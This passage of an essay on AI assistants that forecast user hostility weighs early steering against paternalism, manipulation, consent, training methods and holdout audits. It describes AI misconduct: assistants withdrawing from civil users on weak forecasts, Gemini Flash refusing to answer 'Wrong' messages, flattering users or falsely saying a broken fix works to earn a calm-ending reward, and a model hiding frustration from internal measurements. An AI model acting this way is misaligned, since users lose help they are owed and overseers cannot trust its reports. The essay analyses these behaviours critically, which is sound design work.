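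The game made retaliation easy by letting players use loud noise to distract their opponents, so some of what Snyder and Swann counted as hostility may have been tactics. The researchers also used instructions and leading questions to shape how targets saw themselves, but did not check whether this had worked. An assistant has no noise weapon and rarely returns an insult, so the first step towards hostility should be weaker. But a forecast can still affect users who don't know about it by changing how the assistant treats them, just as the targets reacted to the noise rather than the questionnaire.

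### How strong are these effects?

Direct replications of the noise experiment seem to be scarce, and another well-known finding on hostility has replicated poorly. In an experiment by Srull and Wyer, people who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated a fictional man about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. According to a report in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, 26 replications with 7,373 participants found a difference of 0.08 points. These studies tested how people judge someone, not how they treat them, so they don't refute Snyder and Swann. The gap between the original result and the replications is still a good reason not to rely on the size of an effect from one small study.

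Research on teachers' expectations is far more extensive. In the classic design, researchers pick pupils at random and tell teachers that these pupils have unusual promise. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) notes that Robert Rosenthal, who ran the first such study, soon repeated it at another school and found no effect. Only slightly over a third of later attempts found a statistically significant effect. Chance alone would produce a significant result in about one in twenty, so the effect is probably real but hard to reproduce. When researchers planted the expectation at the start of the school year, Biggs reports, 63% of the chosen pupils scored above the median of the others on IQ tests, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

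*Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, a review of 35 years of this research, concludes that the effects are typically small and may be more likely to fade than to build up. However, they may be powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups. Biggs describes data from Michigan in which moving from the lowest teacher expectation to the highest predicted a rise from a C to a B+ in mathematics for African American students. This is weak evidence about how users respond to an AI assistant, but if they respond similarly, false alarms could do the most harm to some of the people who already get the most of them, such as speakers of African American Vernacular English.

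Jussim (2017), in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, calls expectation effects "weak, fragile, and fleeting" on average. Jussim argues that people's expectations of each other mostly match reality because they reflect it, not because they create it. Merton's story of a solvent bank destroyed by a run may also be a poor guide. Biggs finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent American banks, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, on which Merton based the story.

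These are good reasons to expect most users not to mind an unnecessary check-in. But teachers know their pupils and are usually right about them, whereas if 1% of conversations turned hostile, about 98% of the warnings from a forecaster with Gemma2's error rates would be false alarms. With that many false alarms, even a weak effect on users could provoke more hostility in total than the steering prevents.

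Someone who expects an unpleasant partner may also compensate by being especially friendly, and the partner may then respond warmly (Tong and Walther, 2015). Researchers usually study this between strangers getting to know each other. Assistants are probably more inclined to compensate than to retaliate, although extra warmth won't help the debugging user much if the code still crashes.

### How an assistant could provoke a user

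Reactance is the urge to resist when a freedom seems threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people try to restore a threatened freedom, sometimes by doing what someone has discouraged. The debugging user is free to be blunt. If the assistant says "Let's keep this respectful", it is telling them how to speak, and they could respond with an insult to reassert that freedom.

Reactance may have affected both the Reddit users who resented a chatbot's questions about their removed comments and the Wikipedia editors whom administrators publicly told to cool down. But neither study measured it, and people can dislike condescension without feeling that their freedom is threatened. Reactance could even make the prediction wrong, since a user who learns that the assistant expects an insult might stay polite to disprove it.

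The table lists four ways in which an assistant could provoke hostility, with the support for each.

| What the assistant does | Why the user might turn hostile | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts a guarded tone | The user gets a colder answer and responds in kind | Snyder and Swann found something similar between people; applying it to assistants is conjecture |
| Comments on the user's mood | The comment sounds like an accusation or an order | Indirect evidence from Reddit and Wikipedia, without a controlled test of the comment itself |
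| Apologises again instead of fixing the problem | The user has waited for another reply and still has the bug | Zeng and colleagues found an association in chatbot logs, which doesn't establish cause |
| Writes a note that the user is hostile | The note makes later replies more guarded | Conjecture |

A note such as "User is hostile" could have a longer effect than one cold reply. A language model writes each answer using the text it has been given, which can include its own earlier notes and memories from other conversations. The note would then play much the same role as the false questionnaire. If the next fix works and the user writes "OK, that's progress", the predicted risk of hostility may fall, but the note stays until something removes it, and it could affect the reply to a harmless question the following week.

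Biggs observes that false beliefs survive more easily when one side has power and the other can't challenge those beliefs. A user can't correct a note they can't see. If the assistant needs a note, it would do better to record the state of the task: "Three fixes failed. The script still crashes on an empty date field." This leaves out the guess about the user and keeps the information needed for the next fix.

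### How much provocation would cancel the benefit?

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are bound to turn hostile if the assistant carries on as before. With the error rates that Gemma2 had on Reddit arguments, the system would trigger in 76 of them and raise about 3,390 false alarms. If steering averts hostility in a fifth of the 76, it prevents about 15 hostile endings. Let q be the share of false alarms in which steering provokes hostility. The harm cancels the benefit when

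$$3{,}390 \times q = 0.2 \times 76, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx 0.45\%$$

or about 1 false alarm in 220. Above that, the assistant causes more hostility than it prevents. If a check-in angered 1 civil user in 50, as in the earlier example, it would provoke about 68 hostile endings to prevent 15.

The one-fifth success rate is invented. If steering averted half of the 76, the break-even point would rise to about 1.1%. A higher base rate would raise it far more than a better forecaster would. The break-even point would be 0.52% with the error rates of Kim and colleagues' waiting rule, and 0.72% with those of the people in their game. If 1 conversation in 10 were going to turn hostile, it would be about 4.9% even with Gemma2's error rates.

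Harm at this level would be easy to miss. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen false alarms at the break-even rate would have about a 64% chance of finding no provoked user. The usual scores would also be misleading, because they count a provoked insult as a correct forecast. The next table applies these scores to the same 10,000 conversations.

| | No steering | Steering averts a fifth and provokes nobody | Steering averts a fifth and provokes 1% of false alarms |
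|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end in hostility | 100 | 85 | 119 |
| Of these, conversations with a trigger | 76 | 61 | 95 |
| Apparent precision | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Apparent recall | 76% | 72% | 80% |

The harmful version has the best precision and recall. The helpful version appears worse than doing nothing, because every insult it prevents makes a correct forecast look like a false alarm. A developer who used these scores to choose between them would pick the version that caused 19 extra hostile conversations.

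The calculation gives equal weight to a provoked insult and a prevented one. One could reasonably give the provoked insult more weight, since the user would have stayed civil if the assistant had left them alone. That would lower the break-even point further.

### Better answers may provoke nobody

The strength of this objection depends on what the assistant does. A user might resent a comment about tone but probably wouldn't resent a working fix. If the assistant only tests the code before sending it, the provocation rate could be close to zero, or negative if the better answer calms people whom the system had no reason to flag. Any hostility it prevents would then be a gain, even with thousands of false alarms.

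Quiet steering can still do harm because a user, like the targets in the noise experiment, can react to a shorter, colder answer without knowing what prompted it. Even a careful fix could annoy the user if the tests take several minutes, because someone who has just written "Just answer the question" is likely to notice the wait.

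## When is early steering paternalistic?

The user has no say in a silent adjustment, even if it annoys nobody. Paternalism is interfering with another person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Most philosophical work on paternalism concerns governments, doctors and families, so applying it to an assistant takes some judgement.

### Three conditions

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

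1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will be good for Y.

Clear cases of interference include threatening someone, lying to them, imposing conditions on them and withholding information they have a right to. Acting without someone's consent is broader than acting against their wishes, because a person who doesn't know what is happening has neither agreed nor refused. An assistant that silently adjusts its behavior therefore acts without the user's consent, unless the user agreed to it beforehand.

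The third condition depends on the motive. If an assistant stops working on the bug because it predicts the user would be better off with a break, it is acting for the user's good. If it stops because the developer wants to record fewer insults, it isn't acting paternalistically, though its conduct may be harder to defend.

The table applies the definition to each action, assuming that the assistant acts for the user's good and hasn't asked first.

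| Action | Does it interfere with the user's choices? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent adjustment: a more careful fix | No, because the user asked for working code | No |
| Silent adjustment: a shorter, blander answer | Yes, if it leaves out something the user needs | Often |
| Open check-in | Slightly, if the assistant holds back an answer until the user replies | Rarely |
| Change of subject or approach | Only if the user can't easily decline | Sometimes |
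| Soft withdrawal | Yes, because the user loses help for now | Yes |
| Hard disengagement | Yes, and the user has no way to resume | Yes |
| Passing the conversation to another model | Hardly, if the new model does the same work | Rarely |
| Passing the conversation to a person | Yes, because a stranger reads what the user wrote | Yes |

One could object that nobody has a right to an assistant's help, so withdrawing it doesn't interfere with anything. Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which a father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what freedom the father has taken away. The objection has some force for a free chatbot, but much less for a paid coding assistant that stops with the user's files half edited.

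*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that largely avoids this problem. It also counts interfering with a person's decision-making and acting with indifference to their values or preferences. A blander answer would probably qualify, since a user who doesn't know what the assistant left out can't make a good decision about what to try next.

### Does anger make a choice less voluntary?

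Calling an action paternalistic doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Soft paternalists accept interference only when the person isn't choosing voluntarily or doesn't know an important fact. Dworkin illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

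Under Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism, others may offer information or point out a mistake in someone's reasoning, but they must respect whatever the person then voluntarily chooses. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) likewise describes soft paternalism as interfering only with actions that the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way.

Rage can make a choice less voluntary, and some ConvoWizard users said its warnings had kept them from posting something they might have regretted. This gives soft paternalists some reason to act before an insult. But the debugging user knows that three fixes failed and has made a clear request, so they are unlike the person who doesn't know the bridge is damaged. Even if the user was about to lose their temper, soft paternalism would support a brief check-in, not a withdrawal. Hard paternalism could support more, but only to prevent serious harm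 to the user, and insulting a program rarely harms the user much.

Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. Making someone wear a seatbelt interferes only with their means if they already value safety over convenience. But if a motorcyclist would rather feel the wind in their hair than be safer, making them wear a helmet interferes with their ends. The debugging user's end is working code, and asking for the exact error message serves it. Steering the user towards politeness serves it only if politeness gets the bug fixed sooner, and the evidence for that is correlational. Steering meant to make the user a better person is what Dworkin calls moral paternalism, which few people would want from a coding tool.

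### Protecting someone else

If an assistant in a group chat steers one member away from insulting another, it isn't being paternalistic, because it is acting to protect the other member. Most people accept more interference to protect others than to protect someone from themselves.

However, protecting others justifies an action only if it helps the person at risk and any burden it imposes is in proportion to the danger. Falling silent in the group chat would not help, because the two members could carry on arguing without the assistant. The justification also ends when the danger does, so if the argument cools down, the assistant has no further reason to treat either member differently.

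The case for protecting the assistant itself is harder to assess, because nobody knows whether an insult can harm it. Even if insults can harm it, an assistant that waits can still set a boundary after the first one, and some versions of Claude can end an abusive conversation. Withdrawing on a prediction would therefore spare the assistant little more than the first insult. Where hostility is rare, it would also abandon far more users who would have stayed civil than users who would have turned hostile. So concern for AI welfare gives little reason to withdraw early.

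### Why act before the insult?

An early response can be much milder than a late one. A tested fix might be enough while the user is only annoyed, but after several insults the assistant may stop helping altogether. A user who would have reached that point loses far less from a short question early on than from losing the assistant's help.

Early steering can also be part of what the user asked for. Dworkin writes that any sensible view must distinguish good done to people at their request from "good thrust upon them against their will". The debugging user asked for a fix that works, so testing it first is part of doing what they asked.

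Attentive people steer early without asking permission. A colleague who has given two wrong answers will usually check the third, and nobody expects them to announce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses the work of the philosopher Marcia Baron, who describes manipulativeness as a tendency to influence others too much or in the wrong way. The opposite extreme is failing to offer helpful advice. An assistant could have that fault if it kept sending untested code to avoid presuming anything about the user's mood.

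Having to choose some tone for a reply doesn't make every reason for choosing it acceptable. Some defenders of early steering might argue that an assistant can't help influencing the user, because every reply has some tone and length. People make the same argument for nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives a counterexample in which passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into each other, but a man travelling to a job interview isn't entitled to bump a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes.

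### When the anger is justified

The debugging user has a good reason to be annoyed, and they are also telling the assistant that the last fix failed and that they don't want another long explanation. An assistant that treats the annoyance as a danger could easily miss both points.

The assistant can also end up judging the user's tone instead of answering the complaint. If it starts with "Let's keep this respectful", the user has to defend their tone before getting help with the problem. A second user who reported the same three failures more gently would get a fourth fix. This unfairness would most affect people whose writing tends to be misclassified by models as angry, such as speakers of African American Vernacular English.

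None of this entitles the user to insult anyone. Anger can be justified even when an insult isn't, which is a reason to respond to the two differently.

### Answering for something that hasn't happened

People should not have to answer for what someone merely predicts they will do. Philosophers have tested this principle by asking whether we may punish someone before they commit an offence. Christopher New argued in 1992 that such punishment isn't necessarily wrong if we know beyond reasonable doubt that the person will commit the offence. On this view, the main obstacle is that we rarely know enough about the future. Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that the person is still innocent, and that respecting them means leaving them the chance to change their mind.

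A hostility forecast fails New's test, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even if 1 conversation in 10 turned hostile, only about 20% of a Gemma2 trigger's alarms would be correct. Smilansky's reply to New would apply even to a much better forecast, because a user who has typed an insult can still delete it before sending it.

Early steering also differs from New's case because it is meant to prevent the offence, whereas in New's case the offence still happens after the punishment. If the steering works, any penalty has fallen on someone who never insulted anybody.

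How much of this applies depends on whether the steering is a penalty. Punishment normally combines deliberate hardship with blame. A more careful fix involves neither. Asking which error appeared takes a few seconds of the user's time and blames nobody, but a comment about respect does imply blame. Soft withdrawal is a real hardship, however kindly the assistant words it. Hard disengagement comes closest to punishment, because some assistants already use it in response to repeated abuse. A user who got the same response because of a forecast would face that consequence without having been abusive. Wikipedia similarly lets administrators mediate on a hunch but not block anyone.

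People accept quarantine, which imposes a hardship without blame, because the danger to others is serious. A developer could defend withdrawal as prevention of the same kind, but a possible insult to a coding assistant is a much smaller danger, and the assistant has milder ways to reduce it.

### Tact or manipulation?

Silent adjustment can also be manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but most accounts emphasise one of three features.

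| What makes influence manipulative | How it works | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| It gets around the person's reasoning, often by staying hidden | The person doesn't know about the influence and couldn't easily find out | Leave out bad news about the code to keep the user calm |
| It tricks the person | The person ends up with a false belief, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation | Write "Great progress!" after a fix that changed nothing |
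| It puts pressure on the person | Resisting becomes awkward or costly, though not impossible | Write "I find this upsetting, and I may have to stop" |

Each account leaves out some familiar cases, since nagging and guilt trips are hardly hidden and peer pressure needn't involve a trick. Together, though, the accounts cover most of what a user could reasonably complain about.

Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and also contrary to what the person presumably wants. An assistant that tests a fix without mentioning it meets neither condition, but one that omits a known fault in the code because the user might get angry probably meets both.

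Choosing calmer words is a less clear case. According to the encyclopedia's entry, Shlomo Cohen counts many of the ways people smooth over awkward moments every day as manipulation, but argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad". Others would call the same behaviour tact and keep "manipulation" for something worse. Either way, an assistant does nothing wrong by leaving out a fourth apology or putting the answer first, because the user still gets the whole truth about the code in a form that is easier to read.

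Soothing the user is more questionable. Robert Noggle, who defends a version of the trickery account, argues that an emotion can be faulty when it doesn't fit the situation. If three fixes failed because of the assistant's mistakes, some annoyance is fitting. Warm phrases meant to make the user less annoyed than the facts warrant would be manipulative on this account, even if the user felt better afterwards. A working fix also reduces the annoyance, but by removing the reason for it.

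A language model might manipulate people without intending anything. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different designs for an online platform, keeps whichever ones produce more of a target behaviour, and could end up using tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. A system that kept whichever replies led to fewer insults could similarly learn to flatter people or make them feel guilty. Michael Klenk's account covers such cases by defining manipulation as careless influence, meaning influence exerted without regard for whether it shows the other person good reasons. On a related view, the algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent such influence.

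### Would the user object on finding out?

Dworkin considers the idea that a hidden nudge limits someone's autonomy if, on learning of it, they would reject it and it would stop working. If the debugging user learned that the assistant ran the fourth fix before sending it because the first three had failed, they would probably approve, and the code would work just as well. If they learned that the assistant shortened its explanation because a model had scored them as likely to become abusive, they would probably resent it and ask for the full explanation.

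Some users might approve of the tested fix but still object to the scoring. A developer can avoid that problem here because three failed fixes justify running the code even without a forecast of hostility.

Disclosing a forecast to users may itself offend them. "There is a 20% chance that you will insult me" is an accusation, and most users who received it would have stayed civil.

That is a good reason not to announce forecasts mid-conversation, but it doesn't justify keeping the practice secret. Dworkin distinguishes several degrees of openness. In one experiment, a picture of eyes above an office coffee machine led people to pay for their coffee more often, though most of those questioned hadn't noticed it or hadn't connected it with payment. Students in a cafeteria can see where the food is, but may not realise that someone arranged it to improve their diet. The purpose of a health warning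 on a cigarette packet is obvious.

An assistant can be open about what it changed and why without mentioning hostility. For example, it can say, "I ran this on your sample file before sending it." The developer can explain on a settings page that the assistant estimates tension and may change its replies in response. If a user asks whether a forecast affected a reply, the assistant should answer honestly.

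In a study of end-of-life care by Loewenstein and colleagues (2014), which Dworkin cites, a default option was just as effective when people knew that someone had chosen it because it usually works. The finding concerns medical choices, but it is some evidence that steering can work without being secret.

A settings page doesn't make every tactic acceptable, however. Cass Sunstein, one of the main defenders of nudges, holds that officials should at least not hide their actions from the public. Dworkin points out that a government could meet this minimum by announcing that it would use subliminal messages on television, and people could still object to them as manipulation. A published policy of making users feel guilty would be open to the same objection.

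Lying to the user is worse than staying silent. Suppose the assistant expects an argument and writes "I've tried everything I can" when it has another fix available. Even if it means to spare the user more frustration, it has denied them information they need to decide whether to continue. Dworkin considers such lies wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and avoiding a possible insult is unlikely to.

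### What developers have published

The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI intends its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as possible at this lowest level to "maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". It also states that it will not allow people to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

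OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. Some of its models also reason in hidden text before they answer. A user could therefore read every published rule and still not know that a particular reply was shorter because the model expected an insult.

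OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respecting user freedom and behaving safely among the Spec's aims. These aims can conflict when a user threatens someone, but a terse request for working code raises no safety concern.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, warns against condescension and moralising. If Claude is reluctant to tell someone how it is influencing them, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. This is close to asking whether the user would object if they found out. The constitution also allows Claude to set boundaries openly with users who insult or abuse it. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

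OpenAI calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", whereas Anthropic describes the kind of entity it would like Claude to be. A developer who thinks of the assistant purely as a tool can't justify withdrawal as a way to protect it. Anthropic can, at least in principle, but setting a boundary after an insult is different from setting one because the assistant predicts an insult.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft focuses on keeping people in control of very powerful AI and is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). A curt message about a parser raises a much smaller concern, but an assistant that drops a civil user's task because of a weak prediction of hostility still makes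 a decision that the user would expect to make.

### What counts as consent?

The debugging user's "Just answer the question" is an instruction as well as a possible warning sign. OpenAI ranks a user's explicit request above the assistant's default style, so if checking in is only a default, the request overrides it. The assistant may still need to ask a clarifying question, which OpenAI advises when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. A missing error message could be a good reason to ask one, but a question about how the conversation is going would ignore the request.

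Users could also agree to early steering in advance. Someone who knows they get short-tempered late at night might turn on a setting that lets the assistant suggest a break. This resembles a savings plan that Dworkin describes, in which employees commit now to putting part of a future pay rise into their pension. Because the user chose the setting, the suggestion isn't paternalistic. The user should be able to cancel it at any time, even during an argument, when it is meant to help.

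A setting that is on by default is much weaker evidence of consent. People tend to stick with defaults, which is why employers can raise savings rates by enrolling everyone automatically. Users who leave hostility forecasting on may agree with it, or may never have seen the setting. Some philosophers would ask instead what everyone would agree to if they understood the practice. Nearly everyone would presumably agree to tested code, but very few would agree to lose the assistant's help because of a forecast that is usually wrong.

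The business that runs an assistant, often called the operator, can instruct it to step in early. For example, an airline could tell its support assistant to pass tense conversations to a person. OpenAI ranks such instructions above the user's, so the assistant has permission to follow them, but the customer hasn't agreed to them. OpenAI notes that users may not know about a developer's instructions and may have different goals.

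OpenAI partly relies on competition to deter developers from restricting users too much, because it expects those who do to lose customers. That works for restrictions people notice. A customer who gets a blander answer because of a hidden forecast has no reason to switch airlines, since they don't know a fuller answer was available. An employee whose company has chosen the assistant may not be able to switch at all. In both cases, the operator can at least tell people about the forecasting and let them ask for the full answer.

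## How could early steering be trained and audited?

A developer can teach an assistant to handle tense conversations through written principles, example replies, comparisons between replies, or practice with simulated users. Each method can reward something other than what the user needs, so the developer also has to audit the finished assistant. Three experiments from 2026 show how training affects a model's steadiness under pressure, but none tested whether a model can forecast hostility.

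### Written principles

In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own replies using written principles, and the developer trains it on the results. This rewards replies that the grading model judges to fit the principles. "De-escalate tense conversations" would be a poor principle, because a soothing reply that doesn't fix the user's problem could satisfy it. A better one might be: "After a failed fix, test the next one before sending it. Don't comment on the user's tone unless they have insulted someone."

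Even with a specific principle, a grader can approve the wrong reply if it misreads the user. For example, it could mistake African American Vernacular English for anger and approve a guarded reply to a calm user.

### Example replies

A developer can also write good replies to tense messages and train the model to reproduce them. This training rewards resemblance to the examples, so if many of them include "I ran this on your sample file", the model could learn to write that sentence without running anything.

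Training on warm examples can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four small models on a standard collection of empathetic dialogues, and three of them became more compliant with such requests. The compliance rate of one, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 40% to 75%. Cheung and Yang suspect that models learn warmth and compliance together because the two nearly always occur together in ordinary dialogues.

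They tried to separate the two by changing the users. GPT-4o rewrote real conversations so that the users were sceptical, direct and resistant to social pressure, while the assistant was warm and de-escalating. Models trained on these pairs stayed warm and complied with fewer harmful requests than before training. The difference from ordinary warmth training was less clear. After correcting for multiple tests, it was statistically significant for one of the four models on direct harmful requests and two of the four on more elaborate attacks. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

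This suggests that a model can learn to be warm without giving in. But the safety tests mostly used single harmful requests, and the debugging user isn't asking for anything harmful. Nobody measured whether the warm replies calmed anyone. The rewritten users were also disagreeable from the start, so the models never had to predict who would become hostile.

### Examples with side effects

Training examples that have nothing to do with hostility can also change how a model reacts to it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small training sets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unwanted behaviours. They found 6,575, of which 1,279 make a model lose its composure when a user is hostile, for example by despairing, apologising over and over, or insulting the user back. A model trained on one of these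 sets, which consists of everyday questions, responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

Reading the data is a poor way to catch this. When 21 machine-learning researchers guessed which behaviour a dataset would cause, they were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

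Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for these sets, so their numbers don't show how often a developer would create one by accident. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers retrained the model. Still, 72% of the sets also affected all five other models they tried. A developer who adds examples of calm replies should therefore test the finished model with hostile and blunt users, however harmless the examples look. The study's test wouldn't be enough for early steering, because it uses single messages that are already hostile.

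### Preference comparisons

In preference training, the developer shows the model two replies to the same message and marks one as better. The model learns to produce replies like the better one more often and replies like the other less often. In an experiment on Gemma, Google's family of open models, preference training worked where training on example replies failed.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models puzzles and questions and rejected every answer over three to eight turns. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version reached a score of 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's most extreme replies broke down into pleas and strings of emoji.

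Training Gemma on 650 calm replies did not reduce its frustrated replies. Training it on 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to the same puzzle, cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to ordinary questions and to aggressive or sarcastic users, and scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not fall. The pairs probably worked better partly because they showed the model what to avoid as well as what to copy.

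The training was better at preventing spirals than at stopping them once they had started. When the researchers started the trained model partway through a very distressed reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. The researchers also worried that the training might hide the frustration without removing it. Measurements inside Gemma suggested that the training had reduced both the frustration and its outward signs, but the researchers warned that a more capable model could learn to suppress only the outward signs.

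Of the three experiments, this is the most relevant to the debugging example, because an assistant whose fixes keep failing faces the same kind of repeated rejection. In some of the bad reactions, the model also withdrew. Gemini Flash told one user, "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages". A steadier model should be less likely to abandon someone who is only reporting that a fix failed. But the rejections came from a script, so Soligo and colleagues could not measure whether a calmer reply would have calmed the user. The model also made no forecasts.

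Preference training rewards whatever the people or models judging the replies prefer, which can include flattery. A developer should check the code in both replies before comparing their tone.

### Practice with simulated users

In reinforcement learning, the assistant holds whole conversations and receives a score at the end. Doing this with real users would mean experimenting on them, so developers use simulated ones. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) records each simulated user's state, including their trust in the assistant, an emotion with its target and cause, and what led them to end the conversation. These details would help because they distinguish anger at a bug from anger at the assistant, and a satisfied user from one who gave up.

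The obvious reward is a calm ending, but an assistant can earn it without helping. It can flatter the user, agree with a wrong diagnosis, or end the conversation before anyone gets angry. A better reward would also count the task, accuracy and fair treatment:

$$R = T + A - \tfrac{1}{2}H - D$$

T is 1 if the task was done, A is 1 if what the assistant wrote was accurate, and H is 1 if the conversation turned hostile. D measures, from 0 to 1, how much worse the assistant treats a blunt but civil user than a polite one with the same problem. The weights are illustrative.

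| What happens | Reward for calm alone | T | A | H | D | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends a tested fix and the user stays civil | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The assistant sends a tested fix and the user insults it anyway | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The assistant praises the user and says that a broken fix works | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant agrees with the user's wrong diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
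| The assistant ends the conversation when the user is curt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A reward for calm alone ranks the flattering reply above a working fix that happened to meet an insult. The combined reward reverses that.

The developer should measure T by running the code, because a simulated user can be satisfied with a fix that doesn't work. To measure D, the developer can run each conversation twice, with a blunt user and with a polite one, and compare the quality of the work, the assistant's willingness to continue and any remarks it makes about tone. A shorter explanation shouldn't count against the assistant if the blunt user asked for one.

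The formula would still give a score of 1 to an assistant that honestly gave up on every difficult task, whoever asked, and a score of 0 to one that tried and got the answer wrong. Counting accuracy only after a real attempt would close most of this loophole. The assistant may also learn to do whatever scores well in the simulation, so good training results would justify starting a trial with real users but could not replace it.

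If the developer also trains a forecaster, it should have a separate reward based only on conversations without steering, because a correct forecast looks like a false alarm when steering prevents the insult.

### Logs and holdouts

An audit begins with a log that records the forecast and the action separately. The table shows an example entry, with invented numbers, for the message "Third time. Just answer the question."

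| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast and threshold | 0.72, threshold 0.65 |
| State of the task | Three fixes failed |
| Planned action | Open check-in |
| Group | Holdout |
| Action taken | None |
| Versions | Forecaster 4, assistant 12 |

The developer can use the planned action to compare conversations in which the system checked in with those in which it would have done so but did not.

Next, the developer sets up the random holdout. This is acceptable for mild actions, since users in the holdout still get ordinary service. It would be wrong to withhold help from someone who seemed at risk of harm, or to ignore a credible threat to another person in a group chat, just to measure the effect. In a trial of withdrawal, the ethical problem is with the treated group, because many civil users would lose help to test whether withdrawing it prevents insults.

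It is better to assign users to test groups than single conversations, because a check-in on Monday may change how someone behaves on Tuesday, and return visits can only be measured per user.

The developer then compares hostility, task completion and return visits between the groups. Hostility can fall for bad reasons. For example, the assistant may end conversations sooner, which gives users less time to insult it. Lower task completion would be a sign of this. Return visits are also hard to interpret, because a user may come back with a new task or because the old bug is still there. Reviewers can also use Guey and colleagues' five measures to check whether the assistant offered help without giving any.

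Everyone assigned to steering should stay in that group for the analysis, even if the assistant never delivered the planned action. Dropping people who left before it could would remove some of the users whom the steering drove away.

### How many conversations a holdout needs

Suppose that 1% of flagged conversations turn hostile without steering, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 0.8%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of conversations needed in each group is then about

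$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.01 and $p_2$ is 0.008. This gives about 35,000 conversations in each group, or 70,000 in all. The difference is squared in the denominator, so small effects are very expensive to detect.

| Hostile without steering | Hostile with steering | Conversations in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
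| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 2.2% | 1.76% | 15,700 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |

The third row uses Gemma2's error rates on Reddit arguments and assumes that 1% of conversations turn hostile. The system would flag about a third of conversations, so the developer would need roughly 91,000 to get enough flagged ones.

A smaller holdout leaves fewer users without steering but makes the trial longer. If 10% of flagged conversations are held out, detecting the fall from 1% to 0.8% takes about 21,000 held-out conversations and 190,000 steered ones.

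Real trials would need more conversations than this. If each user contributes ten conversations and these are slightly correlated (0.05), the 35,000 per group becomes about 51,000. Mistakes in labelling hostility matter even more. A detector that catches every hostile conversation but also flags 1% of civil ones would raise the 35,000 to about 74,000, because about half of the conversations it flags would be civil.

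A large company could collect this many conversations quickly, but a small one might never. The small company could measure task completion instead. Detecting a rise from 60% to 62% takes about 9,300 conversations per group, and that improvement would be worth having even if hostility didn't fall.

### Calibration and matched messages

The developer can also use the holdout to check whether the forecasts are calibrated at the real base rate, by grouping conversations by forecast and measuring what share of each group turned hostile. The developer has to exclude steered conversations, because the steering may have changed how they ended. Unflagged conversations can be included, but if the holdout is 10% of flagged conversations, each held-out conversation has to count ten times to keep the proportions right.

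This also takes a lot of data. With Gemma2's error rates and a 1% base rate, about 346 of 10,000 conversations would be in the holdout and 8 of those would turn hostile, which is too few to distinguish a 2% risk from a 4% one.

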